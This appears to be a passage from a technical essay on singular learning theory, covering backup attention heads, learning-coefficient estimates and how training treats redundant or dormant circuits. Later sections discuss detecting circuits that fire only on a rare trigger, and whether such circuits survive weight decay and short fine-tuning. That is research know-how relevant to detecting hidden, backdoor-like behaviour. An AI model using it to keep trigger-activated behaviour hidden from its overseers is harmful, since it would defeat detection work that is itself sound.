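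If the decoder can fail, the saving may disappear. Suppose the decoder is a switch that decides when the backup takes over, and that a faulty switch spoils the output by itself. If the switch fails with probability δ₀ and the two copies fail with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, the answer is wrong with probability about δ₀ + δ₁δ₂. These terms cannot cancel, so both must be small, and λ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, twice its value for one copy with no backup. Protecting the switch requires another mechanism, which can also fail.

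*Simple versus Short* points out that a noisy Turing machine can protect a program by running it several times and taking a majority vote of the answers. This needs no second copy of the code, because the simulator rereads the same symbols and each reading has an independent chance of error. Three runs would cut each symbol's contribution to λ from 1/2 to 1/4. If a program has 1,000 error coordinates and the code for repeating and voting adds 100 unprotected ones, λ is about 250 + 50 = 300, instead of 500 without voting.

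A machine could store this extra code in unused states. Take the earlier table with room for 100 rules and 20 possible errors per rule. A program that uses 6 rules has λ = 60 if every error in them matters. Protection against one error would at best reduce this to 30, but each unprotected rule used for the protection can add 10. Three such rules can therefore cancel the reduction, and copying the input, restarting the program and comparing the answers would surely take more than three. For a program with 60 rules, protection would at best reduce λ from 600 to 300, so it could use up to 29 extra rules and still have a lower λ than before.

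Murfet and Troiani consider it an important open question whether error correction can lower λ overall when errors can also occur in the correcting code. Von Neumann showed that unreliable components can compute reliably if one repeats each step and takes a majority vote, but his result doesn't address the length of the code. If error correction can lower λ overall, the long programs a Bayesian learner prefers should tend to contain machinery that only catches errors.

 

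The weights in a neural network, unlike a noisy Turing machine, stay fixed throughout a computation, so running a circuit with a wrong weight three times gives the same wrong answer each time. Protecting against a wrong weight requires separate copies of the circuit with their own weights, or a part that can compensate for several others. In either case, the totals in the table apply.

### Backup heads in language models

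Researchers have found what looks like backup circuitry in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP layers, which are made of ordinary units. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, from which the network computes its final logits.

The first detailed example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang and colleagues studied one task in the language model GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues measured success by the difference between the two names' logits. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced this difference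 by only 5%, because other heads took over.

The eight heads with the most direct influence after the knockout had behaved in different ways before it. Four already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. At least some of the backups were therefore already doing related work, so the eight were not all idle duplicates of the same circuit.

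*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

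Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally suppress the leading answer and suppressed it less once its support had weakened. The balance shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, changes in the MLP layers accounted for almost all of the response. Only the attention layer's compensation resembles a backup taking over a job. The MLP layers' compensation is closer to how a thermostat works, and it would occur even if no other part of the network could supply the answer.

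Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) instead tested single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, in several families of models. It compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how much that logit changed when the head's output was replaced. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

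Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely across tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that removing a useful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that some basic heads, including those that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have this kind of backup.

### How the repair works

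Some of the repair has nothing to do with spare circuits. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in the correct logit as

(S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

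Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Averaged over many layers, the change in scale made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because the measurements are so noisy.

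They traced another part of the repair to a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. The responsible neurons differed between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

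For the name movers, *Copy Suppression* (2023) found evidence in GPT-2 small's weights of a more specific mechanism. The name movers' output to the residual stream keeps the backup heads from attending to the correct name. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it. This is very close to the toy backup, in which the second part supplies only what the first leaves out.

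### Does the theory explain it?

The theory is compatible with these findings but does not yet explain them. None of these studies measured the learning coefficient, so they can't show that networks with backups have a lower λ than equally accurate networks without them. *Simple versus Short* describes backup heads only as a possible example of learned error correction, and says it is not known whether training favours such correction.

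Incomplete repair is also a problem for an explanation based on λ. Suppose later layers correct 70% of any small error in a head's output. The remaining error is 0.3 times as large, so the increase in loss is 0.09 times as large but still quadratic. Each pinned parameter saves ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and still contributes 1/2 to λ. The total saving could be large over thousands of parameters, but it is constant, and the theorem about error correction does not cover it. Removing a whole head is also a much larger change than the small ones that determine λ, and the network may respond to it differently.

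Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause of self-repair in GPT-2 small. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so training directly favours networks that still work when they lose a part. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied showed self-repair despite being trained without any form of dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small.

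McGrath and colleagues instead suggest a "natural dropout", in which gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, so networks that can tolerate the damage do better. They stress that this is a conjecture. It would be hard to distinguish from a preference for degeneracy by removing components from a finished network, since both favor solutions that keep working when their weights change. Telling them apart would require varying the noise in training and checking whether the amount of self-repair changes with it.

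A third explanation is that the backups exist because they are useful elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers copying names in other kinds of text. They suggest that many layers work by iterative inference, in which each layer adjusts the current guess to reduce its remaining error. Several heads could then do the same job, and the earliest one that detects the need for it usually does it. In support of this, they found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the job were already done. Heads that lack backups are evidence against this as a general explanation, as are circuits whose steps have to happen in a fixed order.

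This seems the most plausible explanation for the name movers, and it fits the complexity calculation for larger copies. A backup built from scratch would be too unlikely for its small bonus to make up the difference, but a head that copies names in other contexts already has the machinery it needs. This explanation also means that the redundancy may exist only on the task under study. *Interpretability in the Wild* notes in a footnote that gradient descent is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can easily look redundant on a small subset of the training data. On the full data, each head may do work that no other head does, and its weights would then add to λ as usual.

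*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) extends the question from damaged components to damaged inputs. It describes a test of whether a model's recovery from corrupted text depends on particular attention heads. The test replaces the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with a uniform average over earlier positions, and tracks recovery layer by layer. This kind of robustness may have a simpler cause than a preference for low λ, because real training text contains errors and a model that is less affected by them predicts the text better.

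## What do measurements on trained networks show?

The complexity costs calculated so far come from small examples where λ can be found exactly. For a trained network with thousands or billions of weights, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling. The estimates agree with some of the exact calculations, but they are much more reliable for comparing similar networks than as absolute values.

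### How the estimate works

The standard method, which Lau and colleagues introduced, starts from a trained solution w* and samples other parameter settings near it. It then measures how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)).

A setting w appears among the samples with probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

As before, nβ replaces the number of examples. The new setting, γ, controls how strongly the samples are pulled toward w*.

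Under the volume law, the volume within a tolerance ε is proportional to ε^λ. If the sampling probability falls as e^(−nβε), the average rise in loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. For one ordinary parameter, the average rise is 1/(2nβ), which gives the usual λ of 1/2. In principle, parts of a network that never affect the loss add nothing to the estimate, however many there are.

The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back toward w*, and adds random noise. The researcher has to choose nβ, γ, the batch size, the step size and the number of steps, and these choices can change the result a lot.

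### How far to trust the numbers

The pull toward w* lowers the estimate. A parameter with excess loss cw² adds nβc/(2nβc + γ), instead of the 1/2 it would add with unlimited data. For the Pythia family of open language models, Urdshals and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At these settings, a parameter with c = 500 adds 0.495, one with c = 5 adds 0.25, and one with c = 0.1 adds 0.01. A low estimate can therefore come from parameters that matter a little as well as from free ones. Rare use also lowers the estimate, because it multiplies c by the frequency of use.

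A badly chosen step size can also make the LLC estimate negative. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a 2023 paper on very small networks, used a step size chosen by hand for each group of solutions. With a bad choice, the sampler could leave a solution and drop into another with lower loss, and the average loss could then fall below L(w*). *Measuring Dead Directions* reports attempts to estimate the LLC at 18 checkpoints of small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Seven attempts failed, because the estimate was negative or because separate sampling runs disagreed.

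Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose exact λ is known. Lau and colleagues compared estimates with the exact values across several orders of magnitude in network size and found that the method can be accurate for these networks. But they tuned the settings once per size class, and the share of sampling steps that passed a standard quality check varied widely between networks. In similar experiments in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), some runs failed because the sampler "blew up". *From Global to Local* (2025) gives a reason to expect such failures. Existing proofs that SGLD converges rest on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks, and degeneracy, the property researchers want to measure, can itself make a sampler diverge.

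Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say that they can't guarantee the accuracy of their values for transformers but have reason to trust the order. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied name mover heads.)

### Several circuits for one task

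The most direct evidence on redundant circuits comes from networks trained on addition modulo a prime p, which often learn several circuits for the task. Each circuit represents the numbers as points on a circle, with its own frequency, and can compute the answer by itself. In a 2023 hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC of networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons.

The LLC did not grow with the number of circuits. At p = 53, different training runs of the same network produced between four and seven circuits, but the LLC estimates were all within about 10% of one another. Across the primes tested, the estimates were close to 8p, or about 424 at p = 53. By the project's count, a single circuit has an effective dimension of at least 4p, or 212 at p = 53. If the effective dimensions of circuits added up, the total would be at least 848 for four circuits and 1,484 for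 seven.

Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the network may need only two of its circuits at a time, so the sampler can damage the others without raising the loss much. This resembles the majority vote of three copies, where two had to work. If a network has c circuits of equal size and any two are enough, the same calculation gives a coefficient c/(c − 1) times that of one circuit. This factor is 4/3 for four circuits and 7/6 for seven, and a fall of about 12% would be hard to see in a spread of 10%. Their suggestion doesn't explain why the estimates were about twice the value for one circuit.

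The result may also depend on the training settings. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the number of circuits to stop mattering only when each circuit is fairly strong. Under heavy regularization, such as strong weight decay, the circuits would be weaker and the network would need all of them, so each would add its own cost. They also note that a network with several circuits has a considerably lower loss than expected from the individual circuits, so the extra circuits are not pure duplicates.

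In the same project, the largest networks had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but their estimates were only slightly higher, which suggests that spare capacity adds little. The estimates depended much more on what the network had learned than on its size. When the task was a random table of answers, which a network can only memorize, the estimate grew roughly as 0.8p², the number of table entries in the training data. At p = 25 that is about 500, compared with about 200 for a network that has learned to add.

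The evidence from list sorting is less clear. *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, a forum post, tracks the LLC of small transformers as they learn to sort numbers. In a model with two attention heads, the heads' functions overlapped most when the LLC peaked. The LLC then fell as each head specialized in its own ranges of numbers. This might suggest that redundancy raises the LLC, but the post says the evidence for a causal link is inconclusive.

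In a model with four heads, by contrast, the LLC fell slightly as a redundant solution formed. Two heads divided the numbers between them, while a third eventually developed nearly the same solution as a model with only one head, so the network had one complete solution alongside another that two heads shared. The heads that overlapped at the LLC's peak in the two-head model were still noisy and unfinished, so their overlap may have had little to do with the high LLC.

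### Single heads and silent layers

Wang and colleagues estimate the LLC of a single attention head, which they call a refined LLC, by freezing all the other weights and sampling only that head's. They applied this method to a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, trained on ordinary text. Heads that follow a simple procedure had low refined LLCs. These included bracket-matching heads and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Heads that memorize many short token sequences had high refined LLCs, and in the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher values.

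Two induction heads looked like duplicates because their complexity on the full training data was almost identical at the end of training. When Wang and colleagues measured them on computer code instead, one had clearly higher complexity. Removing the heads one at a time confirmed that they were partly specialized, since the head with higher complexity on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

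A refined LLC for each head isn't enough to detect redundancy, because the frozen weights can't compensate for changes in that head. In the earlier example of two parts that add their outputs, freezing either part fixes the other, so their separate values sum to 1. For a part and its perfect backup, both separate values are zero. The pair has λ = 1/2 in both cases. Detecting redundancy would require sampling two heads together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate values.

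*Measuring Dead Directions* compares seven optimizers on a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113. With one optimizer, the scaling weights in front of the MLP layer shrank to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the layer received practically the same input for every token. The MLP layer's refined LLC was 0.4 with this optimizer and between 17 and 756 with the other six. This agrees with the calculation that the contents of a dormant circuit add almost no complexity.

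But the estimate leaves out the scaling weights that keep the layer silent, because they are outside the MLP layer and stayed frozen during sampling. A transformer of this width has 128 of them, and if each had to stay at zero, together they could add as much as 64 to the λ of the whole network.

Smaller parts are harder to measure. For a single dead unit in another network, the sampler gave negative values at every setting. In that network, the estimated λ was 147 for one MLP layer and 117 for the whole network. Freezing most of the weights should normally lower λ or leave it unchanged, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong as an absolute value.

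*Measuring Dead Directions* also compares the number of dead units with the LLC of the whole network. Two networks with 508 and 721 dead units had estimated LLCs of 77 and 42, while five networks with 17 to 106 dead units had estimates between 100 and 151. This is what you'd expect if dead units add less to the LLC than live ones. However, the two groups were trained with different optimizers, and within a single training run the number of dead units and the LLC did not show the same relationship. All seven networks also had the same total number of units, so each dead unit took the place of a live one. The comparison therefore can't show how adding a dead unit to an otherwise identical network would change the LLC.

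### When the LLC rises and falls during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) tracked the LLC of two small transformers during training. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters. Its LLC rose while it learned which token tends to follow which, and then common sequences of three or four tokens. The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when heads that attend to the previous token were forming, and rose again as induction heads appeared. The researchers suggest that interaction between heads may have caused the fall, but did not establish this.

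The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a line to examples in its input. Its LLC rose until about step 40,000, then fell until about step 320,000, while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. During the fall, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, so its output came to depend on only a few dimensions. Changes to many other parameters then had little effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. If so, the measured complexity fell partly because parameters lost their influence, as the theory predicts. Over the same period, the network also became worse at handling unusually large inputs, so the parameters that stopped mattering on typical inputs may have been useful on rare ones.

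These are case studies, although similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated training from other random starting points. The networks were probably not at a minimum midway through training, but a strong enough pull toward w* kept the estimates stable.

A study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 gives reason for caution. It used a toy network that has to compress several features into two dimensions. The effective rank of the weight matrix (roughly, the number of dimensions it uses) was expected to stay near 1.81 for a while and then jump to 2, but only about a quarter of 20 runs from different random starts showed this jump. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the LLC also drifted without such a jump. With less sparse data, the network kept two features and went through no transition, yet its LLC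 drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting.

Part of that difference may come from the scale of the loss. Each feature is active 30% of the time in the standard setting and 70% of the time in the less sparse one, so an error in its weights raises the average loss by about 2.3 times as much. At a fixed temperature and pull, this can raise the estimate even if the network's structure is the same. The study is also small and uses only one kind of network.

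Even so, it is good evidence against treating a change in the LLC as a sign that a circuit has formed, and against drawing conclusions from a single run. It casts more doubt on the interpretation of individual stages in language models than on the modular addition result, which compares finished networks across several runs and can be checked against a theoretical value.

### Compression of larger models

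The largest models in these tests are the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Urdshals and colleagues used them to test whether checkpoints with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of equally spaced levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² of about 0.98).

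The theory predicts that λ and the number of levels should rise together. For a network with d weights and a loss tolerance of ε, Urdshals and colleagues derive a requirement of about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. This makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, linear in λ. Over a narrow range, it would be hard to distinguish this from the number of levels being linear in λ.

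The correlation is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. Each line follows one model through training, and both quantities rise with the number of training steps, so anything else that rose steadily during training might fit about as well. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the curves look much the same when they plot the critical number of levels against training steps instead of the LLC. The fits also leave out some checkpoints.

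The estimates of λ are also implausibly low in absolute terms, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With λ = 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 500 bits for the whole network. The formula is meant only for very small tolerances, but Urdshals and colleagues also list the values for large networks as unrealistic.

The test also reveals little about unused capacity, because it rounds every weight equally finely. Suppose half of a network's weights are free and the rest are ordinary. Its λ is half what it would be if all the weights were ordinary, so the formula gives half as many bits per weight. But the ordinary weights still need almost the same precision as before. With half as many of them contributing to the rounding error, the spacing between levels can be √2 times as wide, which saves only half a bit per weight. A network could therefore have much unused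 machinery and look only slightly more compressible. The results do suggest that later checkpoints depend on more precise weights.

Removing whole parts would test redundancy better, and Urdshals and colleagues also tried this. They set the weights of randomly chosen attention heads to zero and retrained the rest of the network for 1,000 steps. The loss rose so unevenly as they removed more heads that they decided not to compare the results with the LLC. Choosing heads at random may be part of the reason, since removing one important head can do more damage than removing several that have backups.

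### Planting a circuit

None of these studies adds an unused or duplicate circuit to a trained network and compares the LLC before and after, which would be the most direct test. *Measuring Dead Directions* comes closest. It describes small networks with planted dead units and pairs of identical units, but it measures the output's sensitivity along particular directions rather than the change in the whole network's LLC. Moving the outgoing weights of two identical units in opposite directions left the output unchanged, while doing the same with their incoming weights changed the output in proportion to the square of the shift. In the second case, the loss grows with the fourth power of the shift, which agrees with the earlier calculation that such a direction adds 1/4 to λ.

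A full test could use units with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, like those in the earlier examples. Each planted unit would leave the function on the training data unchanged, so the loss at the starting point would be the same. A further unit that does separate, useful work would serve as a control. The theory gives clear predictions:

| Added unit | Predicted rise in λ |
|---|---|
| ReLU unit that is off by a margin on all training data | 0 |
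| Tanh unit with zero outgoing weights | 5 |
| Duplicate of a working tanh unit, with the output shared equally | at most about 27 |
| Tanh unit that does separate, useful work | 55 |

The duplicate adds at most 109/4, because one of its 110 weights gives a free direction and each of the others adds at most 1/4. The control would show how much of a real increase can be detected with the chosen settings. If the control raised the estimate by only 10, a rise of zero for a silent unit would be weak evidence that the unit adds nothing.

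Sampling noise would also make a single unit that adds 5 hard to detect, because the estimate of 117 for a whole network had an uncertainty of about 2. Ten such units should add about 50, which would be easy to see. The sampler would have to vary all the network's weights, because varying only the weights under study would hide both compensation between duplicates and the cost of keeping a circuit silent.

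Detecting a circuit that responds only to a rare trigger would require a higher nβ, because a rarely used circuit adds little to the LLC estimate when nβ is low. If one input in a thousand activates the circuit, raising nβ to 30,000 would make it count as used 30 times. Another option is to measure the LLC on data in which the trigger is common. The estimate should then rise by nearly the full contribution of the circuit's pinned weights, while the estimate on data without the trigger should not change.

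## Does gradient descent remove what the theory leaves free?

Singular learning theory ranks regions of parameter space by posterior probability, while gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point. The difference matters most for dormant circuits, whose weights the data don't constrain.

If a ReLU unit is off by a margin on every training input, a Bayesian learner could give it any weights the prior allows, and random weights rarely form a working circuit. Under gradient descent, the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is exactly zero, so they keep the values they had when the unit last affected the output. If the unit was part of a working circuit at that point, the loss will never break that circuit. But gradient descent also can't build a circuit that has never affected the loss, because there is no gradient to shape it. A dormant circuit in a trained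 network is therefore probably left over from earlier training or a by-product of machinery still in use.

If you add Gaussian noise and weight decay to full-batch gradient descent, take very small steps and wait long enough, training in principle samples parameter settings from a Bayesian posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the standard derivation. The noise would scramble a dormant circuit, since nothing restores its weights. However, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of the limits matters. If noisy training runs forever and the noise is then reduced toward zero, it ends in the posterior, but training with no noise from the start may stop somewhere else.

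### Skalse's criticism

In *My criticism of singular learning theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory can't explain which functions neural networks tend to learn. What a model tends to learn depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting produces. The theory's main theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide class of models, so in Skalse's view they can't explain why neural networks in particular do well with little data.

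Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower λ than the simpler x², but if the data determine the whole polynomial, counting free directions gives the same λ for both. For x⁴, the five parameters whose product must be 1 have four free directions, and setting the other four coefficients to zero leaves six more. For x², the corresponding numbers are two and eight. Both solutions have ten free directions, so λ is 5/2 for each.

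The general point that λ and intuitive simplicity can disagree doesn't depend on this example, and Daniel Murfet accepted it in a reply to the essay. He separated the question of how models with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks actually do so on natural data. Murfet thinks the theory is close to answering the first but far from answering the second, and Skalse agreed that this was an exact statement of the criticism.

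Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random parameters until some fit the data. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that this account can also count as part of singular learning theory, since it too concerns learning in singular models.

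Skalse doesn't object to treating training as Bayesian. Another commenter on the essay thinks the difference between training and Bayesian inference matters more than many people realize, because it is needed to explain why networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorize the answers instead. Skalse rightly asked in reply whether they memorize more often than the posterior would predict.

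The criticism is stronger for dormant circuits than for generalization, because only the prior and the training method determine what happens to a free weight, and the theory's leading terms leave out both.

### How closely does gradient descent resemble random sampling?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two directly in small image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A random walk estimated how many of the possible networks fit all the training images and reach each level of test accuracy. The peak of that distribution is the accuracy you would expect from a randomly chosen network that fits the data. For the base model on handwritten digits, the results were:

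| Training images | Random network that fits | Stochastic gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap generally narrowed with more data across three architectures and two datasets, though for the widest network it was still more than ten points at 600 images. Random batches don't seem to explain the advantage, because full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than small-batch gradient descent in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though often by less than the spread between runs.

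Network shape matters too, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks whose weights are drawn at random until they fit the data generalize worse as they get wider and better as they get deeper. Pakman and colleagues instead found that random sampling usually improved slightly with width. The theorem covers a particular setting, so both results can be right.

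Test accuracy is a poor guide to surplus machinery because a dormant circuit doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs. A randomly sampled network and a trained one could have the same accuracy and very different dormant circuits. The share of random starting points from which training arrives at a given behavior would be more relevant. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes measuring this share, since it is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. The paper itself measures the volume around trained networks, which was smaller for networks that overfit.

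*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a theory of how training differs from Bayesian sampling. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which λ describes how much low-loss space there is near a point and a second number describes how much of that space training can reach. In this model, training eventually settles into a version of the posterior that gives extra weight to accessible regions. The derivation assumes large batches and replaces the gradient noise, which varies by direction, with a single average rate. That averaging is a serious simplification for a silent ReLU unit, whose weights receive no gradient noise.

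The newest comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to this setting, replacing loss with regret, which is how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. A Bayesian learner should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret as it sees more data.

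They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the standard setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in somewhat over 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these three phases.

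The theory predicts this, but so would most accounts in which networks learn simple things first. The last phase is more relevant to surplus machinery, because in every run the LLC gradually fell while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy. They didn't identify which parts of the network became simpler, and they describe the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

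### How fast weight decay works

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, both plausible for a language model, a weight with no gradient shrinks by 0.003% per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.00003).

A circuit can fade faster than its weights. If a signal passes through three weights in a row, its strength is proportional to their product, so the output falls to an eighth by the time each weight has halved. What matters is the sum of the learning rates over all later steps. With a decay of 0.1, the amounts that survive are:

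| Training after the circuit goes dormant | Each weight | Output of a three-weight chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 steps, falling steadily from 0.0003 to zero | 22% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 steps at a constant 0.0003 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Any number of steps without decay | 100% | 100% |

A circuit that goes dormant early in a long training run should therefore largely disappear, while one that goes dormant near the end, when learning rates are usually low, should survive almost unchanged. Short fine-tuning hardly affects the surviving circuit.

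Thresholds can make a circuit stop working suddenly. Suppose a ReLU unit with a bias of −4 switches on only when a trigger raises its weighted input to 5. Many training setups exempt biases from weight decay. In those setups, once the incoming weights have shrunk by a fifth, after about 7,400 steps, the trigger raises the weighted input only to 4 and the unit no longer responds. If the bias decays too, the unit keeps responding, but more and more weakly.

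Weights that a dormant circuit shares with active ones don't follow this schedule. If an active circuit requires a weight of 0.7, the gradient restores what decay removes. When a dormant behavior mostly reuses general machinery, decay wears away only the few weights that serve that behavior alone, such as those that detect its trigger. Losing those weights could still disable the behavior, but the rest of the machinery would remain.

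### Decay as a penalty in the loss

To include weight decay in the free energy, we can add a fixed penalty c‖w‖² to the loss on each example, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Over n examples, an intact dormant circuit adds n · c · ‖w‖² to the free energy. This term grows in proportion to n, so with enough data it outweighs any term that grows like log n.

Suppose a dormant circuit has 50 weights of size 0.1, which makes ‖w‖² = 0.5, and c is 0.00025:

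| Examples | Penalty on the dormant circuit | 25 log n, the usual term for 50 pinned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.25 nats | 230 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 125 nats | 345 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 12,500 nats | 461 nats |

The two are equal at about three million examples. The penalty also changes the learning coefficient, because it gives an otherwise free weight a quadratic loss, so the weight has to stay near zero. Unused weights then add to the network's complexity, and so do dormant circuits, which would add almost nothing without the penalty.

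The result depends on how the penalty scales with the data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* adds a fixed penalty to the loss summed over all n examples, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. The dormant circuit's penalty then does not depend on n, and λ does not change. Ordinary training averages the loss over a batch and keeps the weight decay strength fixed, which is closer to adding a penalty that grows with n to the summed loss.

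But taken literally, a penalty that grows with the dataset would remove far too much. In the example, the penalty is 0.000125 nats per training example, so a circuit that saves one nat per use would have to be used at least once every 8,000 examples to be worth keeping. Without the penalty, about 130 uses are enough in a dataset of any size. Language models trained with weight decay can reproduce many facts that come up less often than once in 8,000 examples.

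Part of the explanation is probably that rare facts share weights with common ones. Another part is the optimizer. AdamW, which is standard for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent root mean square and applies weight decay separately. Suppose a weight receives the same gradient on one step in a hundred and none on the others. Its average gradient is a hundredth of that gradient, but the root mean square is a tenth, so AdamW moves the weight a tenth as fast as if the gradient came on every step, rather than a hundredth as fast. With a weight decay of 0.1, this is enough to hold the weight at a size of about 1.

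This help disappears when the gradient is exactly zero, so AdamW's weight decay removes a circuit that never runs but not one that runs occasionally. The two circuits also differ greatly in how much they add to λ, but a preference for low λ would favor the circuit that never runs, because it adds less.

The effect of weight decay on duplicate circuits depends on how many weights the signal passes through. Suppose a circuit is a chain of L weights whose product must be 1. If k parallel copies split this equally, each has a product of 1/k, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights across all copies is L · k^(1 − 2/L). With single weights, two copies halve the sum, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². With two weights in a row, splitting makes no difference, and with three, two copies raise the sum by 26%. Weight decay should therefore tend to consolidate duplicates of circuits that are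 three or more weights deep, but have no such effect at two weights and favor duplicates at one.

### How gradient noise simplifies a network

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch, so its steps are noisy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that this noise can pull training toward simpler networks. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, the gradient for those weights is zero on every example, so training can never revive the unit. Two units in a layer with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical.

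Training tends to get stuck near such states because the noise weakens as it approaches them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The weight's average doesn't change, but one step up and one step down together multiply it by 0.75, so after 20 steps it has typically shrunk to about 6% of its starting size. In the continuous version, a weight with average growth rate μ and noise ζ shrinks toward zero whenever μ < ζ²/2. The noise can therefore remove a unit even when keeping it would lower the loss slightly.

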